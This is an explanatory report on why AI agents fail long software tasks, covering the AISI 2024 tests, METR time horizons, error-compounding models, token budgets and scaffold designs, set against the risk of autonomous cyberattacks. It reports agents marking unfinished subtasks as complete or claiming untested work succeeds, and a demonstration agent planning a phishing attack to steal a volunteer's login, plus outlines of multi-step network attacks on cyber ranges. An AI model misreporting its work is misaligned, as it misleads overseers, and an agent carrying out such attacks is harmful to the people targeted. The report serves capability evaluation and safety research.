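# Limits of AI agents on long software engineering tasks, and what they show about autonomous cyberattacks

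## The 2024 test results and the terms needed to read them

In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* that agents built on two models completed some short software engineering tasks, but no agent completed a long one. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, running in a loop in which it chooses an action, uses a tool, reads the result and chooses again. The tasks ranged from repairs an expert would finish within an hour to projects that could take the same expert 20 hours.

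Later models have passed that limit. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the strongest models could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. AISI, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, described agents completing a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours in *More compute, more capability*. The 2024 result is now a baseline that shows what agents could do in one month of that year. AISI's description of how they failed does not establish what kind of limit they had hit.

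### How an agent works through a task

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that turns its text into actions. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a scaffold as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling to help the model recover from errors. The tools in the May 2024 tests were a Python interpreter for running code, a bash shell for sending typed commands to the operating system, and a tool for editing files.

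One of AISI's examples of a short task was making a web server, a program that sends out a page when a browser requests it. Suppose the scaffold gives the model a description of the tools and an instruction to make a web server that shows the current time. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and a first command, perhaps to list the files in the working folder. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. The model then writes a dozen lines of Python, which the scaffold saves to a file. When the model tries to start the server, Python returns an error because one line is missing its closing bracket. The model reads the error, corrects the line and starts the server again. The agent may then test the server by requesting the page and comparing the time with the machine's clock, or it may skip the test and report that the server works even if it doesn't.

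The transcript is the full record of every message, action and tool result in such an attempt. Researchers read transcripts because a pass-or-fail score is the same for a server that never started and one that ran perfectly but showed the time in the wrong city.

Each turn of the loop uses tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, most of them a short word or part of a longer one. The token budget caps how many tokens the model may read and write in one attempt. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript and the model rereads the whole transcript every time, then after 24 turns it has read 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 24) = 300,000 tokens, which was AISI's entire budget for a short task. On the same assumptions, the 10-million-token budget for a long task lasts about 140 turns, because doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the reading. AISI did not specify whether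 it counted rereading, and a scaffold that trims the transcript makes the budget last longer.

Any test of an agent is therefore a test of a model, a scaffold and a budget together. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold.

### Horizon, context window and memory

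Chen and colleagues also distinguish three properties that researchers often confuse. The horizon of a task is the number of successive decisions or actions needed to complete it. The context window is the amount of text that a model can attend to at once. Memory is the ability of the whole system, including the scaffold, to keep information available for later steps or sessions.

Task length, context window size and lasting memory can vary independently. An agent can get through hundreds of steps with a small context window if the scaffold keeps replacing old parts of the transcript with summaries, though these may drop a detail that later matters. A model with a very large window has no lasting memory if nothing carries over between sessions. A chatbot that stores its user's preferences has a kind of memory, even if it never faces a long task. Suppose an agent building a web application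 chooses a date format at step 5 and needs it again at step 200. The task sets the distance between the two steps. Whether the decision is still in view depends on the window, and if it isn't, the agent depends on the scaffold having kept a note.

In 2024, AISI used "long-horizon" in a slightly different sense, sorting tasks by the hours an expert would need rather than by number of steps. Hours are a reasonable substitute when the parts of a task depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the counterexample of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which do not amount to a 1,000-hour task because a thousand people could divide them up. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

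Three more terms recur in the research. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and revising it when results differ from what was expected. Execution is carrying out the steps of a plan correctly, including keeping track of what has been done. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to the agent's results. Time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

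### The software tests

According to its *Fourth progress report*, AISI ran its tests in April 2024 on publicly available models, whose names it replaced with colours. It tested five models and chose three of them, Purple, Green and Blue, for the agent tasks.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated time for an expert engineer | under 1 hour | over 4 hours, up to 20 |
| Examples | fixing a problem on a Linux machine; making a web server | building a web app; improving an agent framework |
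| Token budget per attempt | 300,000 | 10 million |
| Attempts at each variant | 10 | 5 |
| Purple and Blue | 20 to 40% completed | none completed |
| Green | under 10% completed | not assessed |

The short tasks came from METR's public example tasks and from GAIA, a public set of problems for general-purpose AI assistants. The long ones came from METR. AISI added one task of its own to each group. Some tasks had several variants of similar difficulty, such as different faults on a Linux machine. The percentages are averages over attempts and variants. AISI lists Green in one sentence among the models that took both kinds of task, but states in another that Green did not take the long ones.

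A score of zero on a single variant is weak evidence, because an agent with a true success rate of one in five would still fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Failure across every long task and both models is much stronger evidence, and it fits the modest scores on the short tasks, where agents failed most attempts at work of less than an hour. But the score counts only finished jobs, and some models reached early milestones on the long tasks before they went wrong.

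AISI then examined why the failed attempts had failed. On short tasks, the models often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors. On long tasks, they made good initial plans but did not test their solutions enough or failed to correct early mistakes. They sometimes invented constraints or treated unfinished subtasks as complete.

This is slightly at odds with AISI's headline finding that the models "were unable to plan and execute sequences of actions for more complex tasks". If the opening plans were good, much of the trouble lay in execution: checking work, noticing errors and keeping an accurate record of what was finished. But planning includes revising a plan when something breaks, so an agent that builds for hours on top of an early mistake has failed at planning too. AISI did not publish how often each kind of failure occurred, so its account does not show how much of the limit came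 from planning and how much from execution.

### The cyber tests

The same exercise measured computer security skill using capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). A CTF is a self-contained puzzle in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The solver can reach the flag only after some preliminary work, such as writing a script to generate a QR code or sending the right queries to a server. Because each flag is a fixed string, a program can check the answers.

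AISI gave every model 83 public challenges written for high-school students, 12 public challenges written for university students and 10 private ones that it had developed with experts. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school set. On the university set, they sometimes reverse engineered a file, which means working out what a program does without its source code, but they made no progress on the other kinds of problem. Cryptography was the hardest category overall. AISI included the private challenges because solutions to the public ones may well have been in the models' training data. The models did about as well on the private set, so memorised solutions probably do not explain the scores.

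The scores of "more than half" here and "20 to 40%" on the software tasks don't show that the models were better at hacking, because AISI scored the two kinds of test differently. It counted a CTF as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, but averaged over all attempts on the agent tasks. An agent with an independent 30% chance on each try would score about 66% under the CTF rule (1 − 0.7³). For the harder challenges, AISI also used a richer scaffold, with the specialist software that human players have.

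Software autonomy and cyber skill belong in one exercise because a model that knows about security can advise an attacker, while one that can also carry out a long series of actions might conduct the attack. AISI named both dangers in its May 2024 account, describing the second as the possibility that malicious actors could set models to attack infrastructure without human oversight. In its progress report from the same month, it described work on tasks that track how far AI systems can help carry out forms of cybercrime from end to end.

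An earlier demonstration had already shown an agent making a sensible plan but failing to carry it out. For the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, AISI worked with METR to present an agent whose only instruction was to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered as the target. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports that the agent planned a phishing attack, a scam that tricks someone into revealing private information. In one instance, it researched the student accurately and drafted a persuasive email, but it failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from and failed to create the fake university website. AISI presented this as an illustration for policymakers, not as a measurement, but it reported the same pattern again in May.

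The May 2024 exercise used software projects as its long tasks and separate puzzles as its security tasks, so it did not test both abilities at once. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes what such puzzles typically leave out: finding a way into a network from outside, establishing a foothold, exploring from within and taking over further machines. Testing these steps requires a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which an agent can safely attempt a whole attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a range AISI now uses, which imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. In May 2024 AISI was still developing long cyber tasks in realistic settings, so any conclusion that the agents tested then could not have carried out a long attack was an inference from software projects and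 short puzzles.

### What the 2024 tests left open

The set of tasks was small and left out those of intermediate length. AISI defined short tasks as taking under one hour and long tasks as potentially taking over four, so the results do not show whether success declined gradually or abruptly between the two.

AISI also used one fairly simple scaffold for the software tasks. AISI based it on ReAct, a published design in which the model alternates between written reasoning and action. On the GAIA benchmark, AISI's scaffold scored 25%, just ahead of a system called FRIDAY at 24% and behind the leader at 32%. This makes a badly built scaffold an unlikely explanation for total failure on the long tasks, but it does not show what the same models could have done with better support. The leading system used several agents working together, an approach that AISI said it meant to explore. In its *Early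 lessons*, published later that year, AISI conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user could.

The token budgets look small in hindsight. AISI allowed 300,000 tokens in 2024 for tasks that would take a person close to an hour, but its later research on computing budgets found that agents typically use millions on an hour-long task. Some of the harder short tasks, and perhaps the longest of the long ones, may have been impossible within the budget. More tokens would probably not have helped the models of the time much, though. AISI has since noted that in cyber tests, extra budget rarely changed the results of earlier models, many of which stopped improving early because they struggled to track the state of their work, recover from failures and plan far ahead.

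The tests covered models from a single month, so they measure what agents could do then but not how quickly that was changing. AISI's chair wrote in the May progress report that the next generation of models might "unlock truly capable agentic systems", and that the institute was uncertain what agents would be able to do by the end of 2025.

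## Why success falls as tasks get longer

AISI's agents finished some tasks of under an hour but none of over four hours. This pattern could come from an abrupt loss of ability somewhere between those lengths, or from a small risk of error repeated over many steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) leans towards the second explanation, observing that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge that single steps need.

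### Compounding error and repair

Suppose an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and it gets each step right with probability p, its step accuracy, regardless of how the other steps went. Its chance of finishing the task is then p^n. Setting p^n = s and taking logarithms gives n = ln(s)/ln(p), the length of task that the agent completes with probability s.

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at an 80% chance of success |
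|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Small gains in accuracy per step therefore produce large gains in the length of task a model can complete. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the error rate, which doubles the task length at which the model has an even chance of success, from 34 steps to 69. Models with 99% and 99.9% accuracy would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the more accurate one could handle tasks ten times as long.

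Real agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent catches and fixes a share r of its errors, its effective error rate is (1 − r) times the original. An agent that is 99% accurate per step and repairs 90% of its errors leaves one lasting error per thousand steps, the same as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none. Under the assumptions used earlier, AISI's budget for a long task allowed roughly 140 turns. If each turn is one step, an agent with 99% accuracy would complete all 140 without an error 24% of the time. If it repaired 90% of its errors, it would succeed 87% of the time.

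This is why the uncorrected mistakes that AISI described matter so much. They mean a low r, which does more damage with every added step. An agent has to detect an error before it can repair it. Python reports a missing bracket at once, but a web server that shows the time in the wrong city runs without an error message, so the mistake goes unnoticed until someone checks the time. An agent that wrongly treats a subtask as finished has no reason to look for errors in it.

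### Ord's half-life model

Steps are hard to count in real work, since one engineer might fix a Linux machine in five commands and another in fifty. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. This chance is called the hazard rate in survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. If the hazard rate is constant, the success rate decays exponentially with task length, as a radioactive isotope does over time, so an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. If the half-life is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h).

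Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If the agent has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The same formula predicts how much shorter the horizon becomes when the user wants more reliability. Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to the required success rate s gives t = h × ln(s)/ln(0.5). For s = 0.8, t is 0.322 × h, so every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. The columns of the table above have the same ratio. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

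Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's results on its original 170 tasks and judged that they matched the data about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to the exponential prediction, given the noise. He cautiously inferred that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. They may have been better at repairing mistakes, though Ord noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same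 effect.

The half-life model also fills the gap in AISI's results. Suppose a typical short task took an expert 30 minutes and an agent completed 30% of them. Its half-life would be about 17 minutes, and its chance of completing a four-hour task would be less than one in 10,000, so a smooth decline in success would have looked like a sudden limit.

### Testing the prediction on GPT-5

METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. From that figure, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, or roughly 18% of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard implies, given its results on longer ones.

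That miss is weak evidence by itself. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes 44. Both horizons also come from one fitted curve with two parameters, so they are not fully independent estimates, as METR (2026) cautions. A few tasks can change the slope of such a curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

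The result also depends on how the curve is fitted. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's data on the original tasks and got a steeper curve for GPT-5, whose slope implies a ratio of about 0.29, close to Ord's prediction. METR also raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes after enlarging and revising its set of tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

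Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only cause of failure, and every task had the same hazard, GPT-5's success rate on each of these tasks would have been between 40% and 63%. METR usually runs each task six times. With those success rates, all six runs would succeed or all six would fail on at most 7% of tasks, but METR saw this on about two-thirds.

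The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. When a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if attempts were independent and the success rate depended only on the model and the task's length.

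### How differences between tasks bend the curve

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. For example, an agent might have a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on hard tasks and 16 hours on easy ones. If half the tasks at every length are hard and half are easy, the agent's average success rate falls quickly at first as tasks get longer, because it starts failing the hard ones. The decline then slows because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks.

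This imaginary agent has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a 50% horizon of 1 hour 51 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. If it attempted each task of 1 hour 51 minutes six times, it would succeed every time on about 31% of the tasks, fail every time on about 31%, and have mixed results on the rest. So a hazard that is constant within each task but differs between tasks can reproduce both the low ratio and METR's split into thirds. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, noting that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would make the overall hazard appear to fall with length.

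Retries help less when an agent fails some tasks every time. An agent that failed only through random slips, with a 50% chance of success on each try, would solve 98% of tasks at least once in six tries. METR's rough figures suggest that GPT-5 would have leveled off at about two-thirds of tasks, because retrying didn't help with the ones it always failed.

### Refits to newer agents

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has a second adjustable number, k, for how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Newer models had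 lower hazards throughout a task, but nearly the same k as older ones.

Under a Weibull curve, the ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon is 0.322^(1/k). This ratio is 0.15 when k is 0.6, and METR's figures for GPT-5 correspond to a k of about 0.67. The outlook for long tasks improves a little. With a k of 0.6, the agent that completes 30% of half-hour tasks now has a 1.5% chance of completing a four-hour task, though it would still usually fail every time in a handful of attempts. The outlook for very reliable work is worse, because the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does. The two curves fit the data about equally well, so Ord considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

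Zhao showed in November 2026 that a k below 1 doesn't necessarily mean agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. The imaginary agent above has a constant hazard on every task, but its pooled results look as if its hazard falls. Zhao proved that no curve of success against task length, whether METR's type or the Weibull type, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precise the measurements.

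Repeated runs can get around this problem. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rises as a task goes on, the two successes are more likely than the one, and if it falls, they are less likely. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. Among models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard in all five on the original tasks and in nine out of ten on the newer set. The result on the newer set is fragile, because none of the ten models showed a clear rise when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

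Even a clear rise would have two possible explanations. The agent might do worse as it goes on, or long tasks might be harder from the start. Zhao tested the second possibility with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a chain of sums in which each answer feeds into the next. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 87% of runs, but when the same 24 steps opened a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 72%. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. In follow-up tests, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest cause. Step accuracy can therefore fall simply because the task is longer, and when it does, p^n with a p measured on short tasks overestimates the chance of success. These were arithmetic exercises without tools, so they don't show how often this happens in agent work.

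### Where the assumptions fail

Errors also cluster within runs, which makes an agent more likely to finish a long task than if errors were independent. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start will make many related errors in that run and few in others. Suppose its step accuracy is 100% in half its runs and 98% in the other half. The average is still 99%, but its chance of finishing 69 steps is 62% instead of 50%, because the errors are concentrated in runs that would probably have failed anyway.

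Steps also vary in difficulty. Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggested that long tasks are difficult because they are more likely to contain one very hard subtask. In Hilton's toy model, the task gets a quantity of random numbers proportional to its length, the agent gets a quantity proportional to its ability, and the agent succeeds if it has the highest number. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so an agent with A numbers succeeds at a task with B numbers with probability A/(A + B). That probability is 50% when B equals A and 80% when B is a quarter of A. The predicted ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.25, the same ratio METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

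Ord replied that the half-life model was a first approximation, a null hypothesis that a better model would probably replace eventually. Ord thought it more natural to see a task as a series of subtasks of varying difficulty, ranging from cases where all are equally hard to cases where a single subtask decides the outcome. Hilton agreed that the ideal model would combine both ideas, since agents also fail at subtasks that are not the hardest, but doubted that the data were good enough to fit such a model.

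The half-life model can account for recovery if it counts only the errors that an agent never repairs. The hazard is then the rate of lasting failure, as in the (1 − r) calculation. That rate stays constant only if the agent repairs late errors as reliably as early ones, which is doubtful once the reason for an early decision has dropped out of its context window. Ord claimed only that the rate was roughly constant.

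Most software tasks also have more than one route to success. If two independent routes each have a 60% chance of working, an agent that can try both has an 84% chance overall. To do so, it must recognise that the first route has failed, rather than mistake unfinished work for finished work, and have enough budget left for the second.

Difficulty for AI models does not rise steadily with the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, so a model's horizon can grow from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in success rate changes the estimate a lot.

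## Experiments that vary the plan, the compute and the tools

An agent that fails a long task may have chosen the wrong steps, carried out the right steps badly or run out of tokens. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing one condition at a time, for example by giving the agent a finished plan or a larger token budget.

### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the task. They gave a language model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the dictionary lists apple as 12, river as −40 and stone as 25, and the words arrive in that order, the correct totals are 12, −28 and −3. The model is given both the plan (the sequence of words) and all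 the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so any mistake is one of execution.

The first experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The models had to state each total immediately, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. That puts its average accuracy at about 95% per turn. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have reached that point at turn 69. Within each family, larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones before reaching it. The task didn't need the extra knowledge that large models can store, which is how researchers often explain the advantage of size.

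Accuracy also fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues checked only whether the model had changed the total by the right amount on each turn, so an old mistake did not count against later turns. To test whether the decline came from the growing amount of text in the context window or from the mistakes in that text, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even with an error-free history, so longer context alone reduced accuracy. It fell further as the share of errors increased.

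Sinha and colleagues named this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and more mistakes are a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes. This is one reason errors might cluster within runs. Larger models handled long tasks better, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a history without errors but did worse after one with errors. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including GAIA, from which AISI took some of its short tasks in 2024.

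### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

They suggested that reinforcement learning may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern the text shows, or that the models may benefit from a fresh start because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The second explanation has some support, since removing old turns from the history also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning.

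Reasoning also let models do more work in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and searched for the largest number of words whose values it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, handled more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These results, from September 2025, slightly overstate how many dependent steps the models can carry out. Numbers can be added in any order, so GPT-5's 2,176 additions did not each depend on the one before.

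Comparing V3 with R1 nearly isolates the effect of reinforcement learning on execution length, but R1 wrote out its reasoning and V3 did not. Models without this training also improved considerably when prompted to reason in writing, so the training probably accounts for only part of the gap. Rewarding long tasks directly is harder. Chen and colleagues observe that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as a task gets longer, because it does not show which steps decided the result. Researchers have therefore built rewards for individual steps.

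### The dispute over planning puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many readers took as proof that language models cannot really reason. The researchers tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules, and used a simulator to check every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a halfway point. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

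In puzzle experiments by Shojaee and colleagues, reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but accuracy fell to almost zero for both kinds once the puzzles were large enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same size when the prompt included the solution algorithm and the model only had to follow it.

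Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the test. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for roughly 12 disks. Some models stopped well before that and wrote remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. No solution exists for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the Apple test marked models as failing these cases. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small.

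The revised version of the Apple paper drops the impossible river crossings and all towers of more than 12 disks, but the collapse remains. With eight disks, the first illegal or mistaken move typically came at about move 40 of 255, which neither a token limit nor a decision to stop early can explain. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the output limit caused the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

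Lawsen's program test and the Apple test measure different abilities. A model that writes a correct program knows the method, and a model that writes out 255 correct moves can also apply it by hand. Lawsen's test is more relevant to a software agent with a Python interpreter. The Apple result when models were given the algorithm fits Sinha and colleagues' argument that these models knew what to do but failed to carry it out.

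*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also supports this reading. Its version of the puzzle has ten disks with shuffled labels, so that a memorised solution is no use, and models have to give only the first part of the solution. Accuracy fell as the requested part grew longer, and the decline fitted a formula for small random errors that accumulate. Accuracy per move apparently also falls as the puzzle grows, as it did in Zhao's chains of sums. If the error rate were constant, a model that usually makes an error by move 40 would fail about 40% of attempts with five disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those.

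Accuracy also collapses in newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy often dropped by more than 50% beyond a certain size. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt drop points to shallow pattern matching. That inference is weak for the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. At a constant 99% accuracy per move, the chance of a flawless solution falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight and almost zero with ten, which would also look abrupt. The newest models in the study came out in late 2025, so its thresholds may no longer hold.

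### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025) used fairly small models without reasoning to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered a single move and included only the information needed for it, so no history of earlier mistakes could build up. The system sampled answers for each move until one led every other by a set number of votes. It also discarded badly formatted or otherwise suspicious responses, because formatting errors often accompany wrong moves.

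In the simple case where each call chooses between one right answer and one wrong answer, is right with probability p, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With p at 99%, requiring a three-vote lead gives about one error per million moves and a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that chance to 99%.

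Sinha and colleagues had found that voting on final answers helped only slightly. By the end of a long task, most runs contain an error, and the errors often differ between runs. Voting after every move removes an error before the next move can build on it. This works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step, so it can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

### Raising the token budget

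An agent may fail a task that it could finish with more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports how AISI and the security company Irregular looked for such cases. Each tested models released in November 2025, and earlier models, on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's scaffold compressed the transcript when it grew too long for the context window.

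The newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, while the older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. A single attempt still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

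In July 2026, AISI reported a broader study that also covered software, mathematics and medicine. The technical paper behind it, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compares three successive generations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Every model had the same scaffold and budget, and attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. The scaffold told the agent whether each submitted answer was correct in the first condition, but only confirmed that it had saved the answer in the second. The agent could keep submitting new answers in both.

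AISI found a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But on two benchmarks, the gains almost disappeared above the budgets that evaluators already use. Going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changes to real software projects.

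How failed attempts ended helps show whether agents lacked tokens or ability. With feedback on each answer, about 99% of the failures on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same wrong solution, so more tokens would probably have led to more repetition. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of failures ended when the token budget ran out, and all six models were still improving at that limit.

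A cap on tokens affects long tasks most. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time the task takes a skilled person. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time. If an agent needs a million tokens for each hour of human work, a cap of 2.5 million will make it fail every task longer than two and a half hours, even if it could do all of them without the cap. Its success rate will fall with task length in the same way as if it were losing track of its work.

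On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the 80% time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that scores on its simulated networks also kept rising with the budget.

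Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more consistently. They used fewer tokens on some tests but not on others. On Terminal-Bench, splitting the full budget into ten attempts raised the average success rate from 66% to 72%, counting a task as solved if any attempt worked. The benefit shrank with each generation, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. This suggests that newer agents recover better within an attempt and depend less on starting again.

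AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. Extra compute helped most when an agent could check its own work, for example by running code, and made almost no difference on a set of medical questions.

### Moving the bookkeeping out of the model

If a different scaffold lets the same model finish more tasks, the earlier failures cannot all have come from a lack of ability in the model. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, split an agent's work among three roles, all played by the same model:

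- The manager keeps a list of what the task requires, what is finished and what the agent has learned. It sets the next subtask and the conditions for completing it, but cannot touch the computer.
- The executor carries out that subtask with a fresh context window, and the scaffold then discards its transcript.
- The auditor inspects the result with read-only tools. The manager can mark work as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

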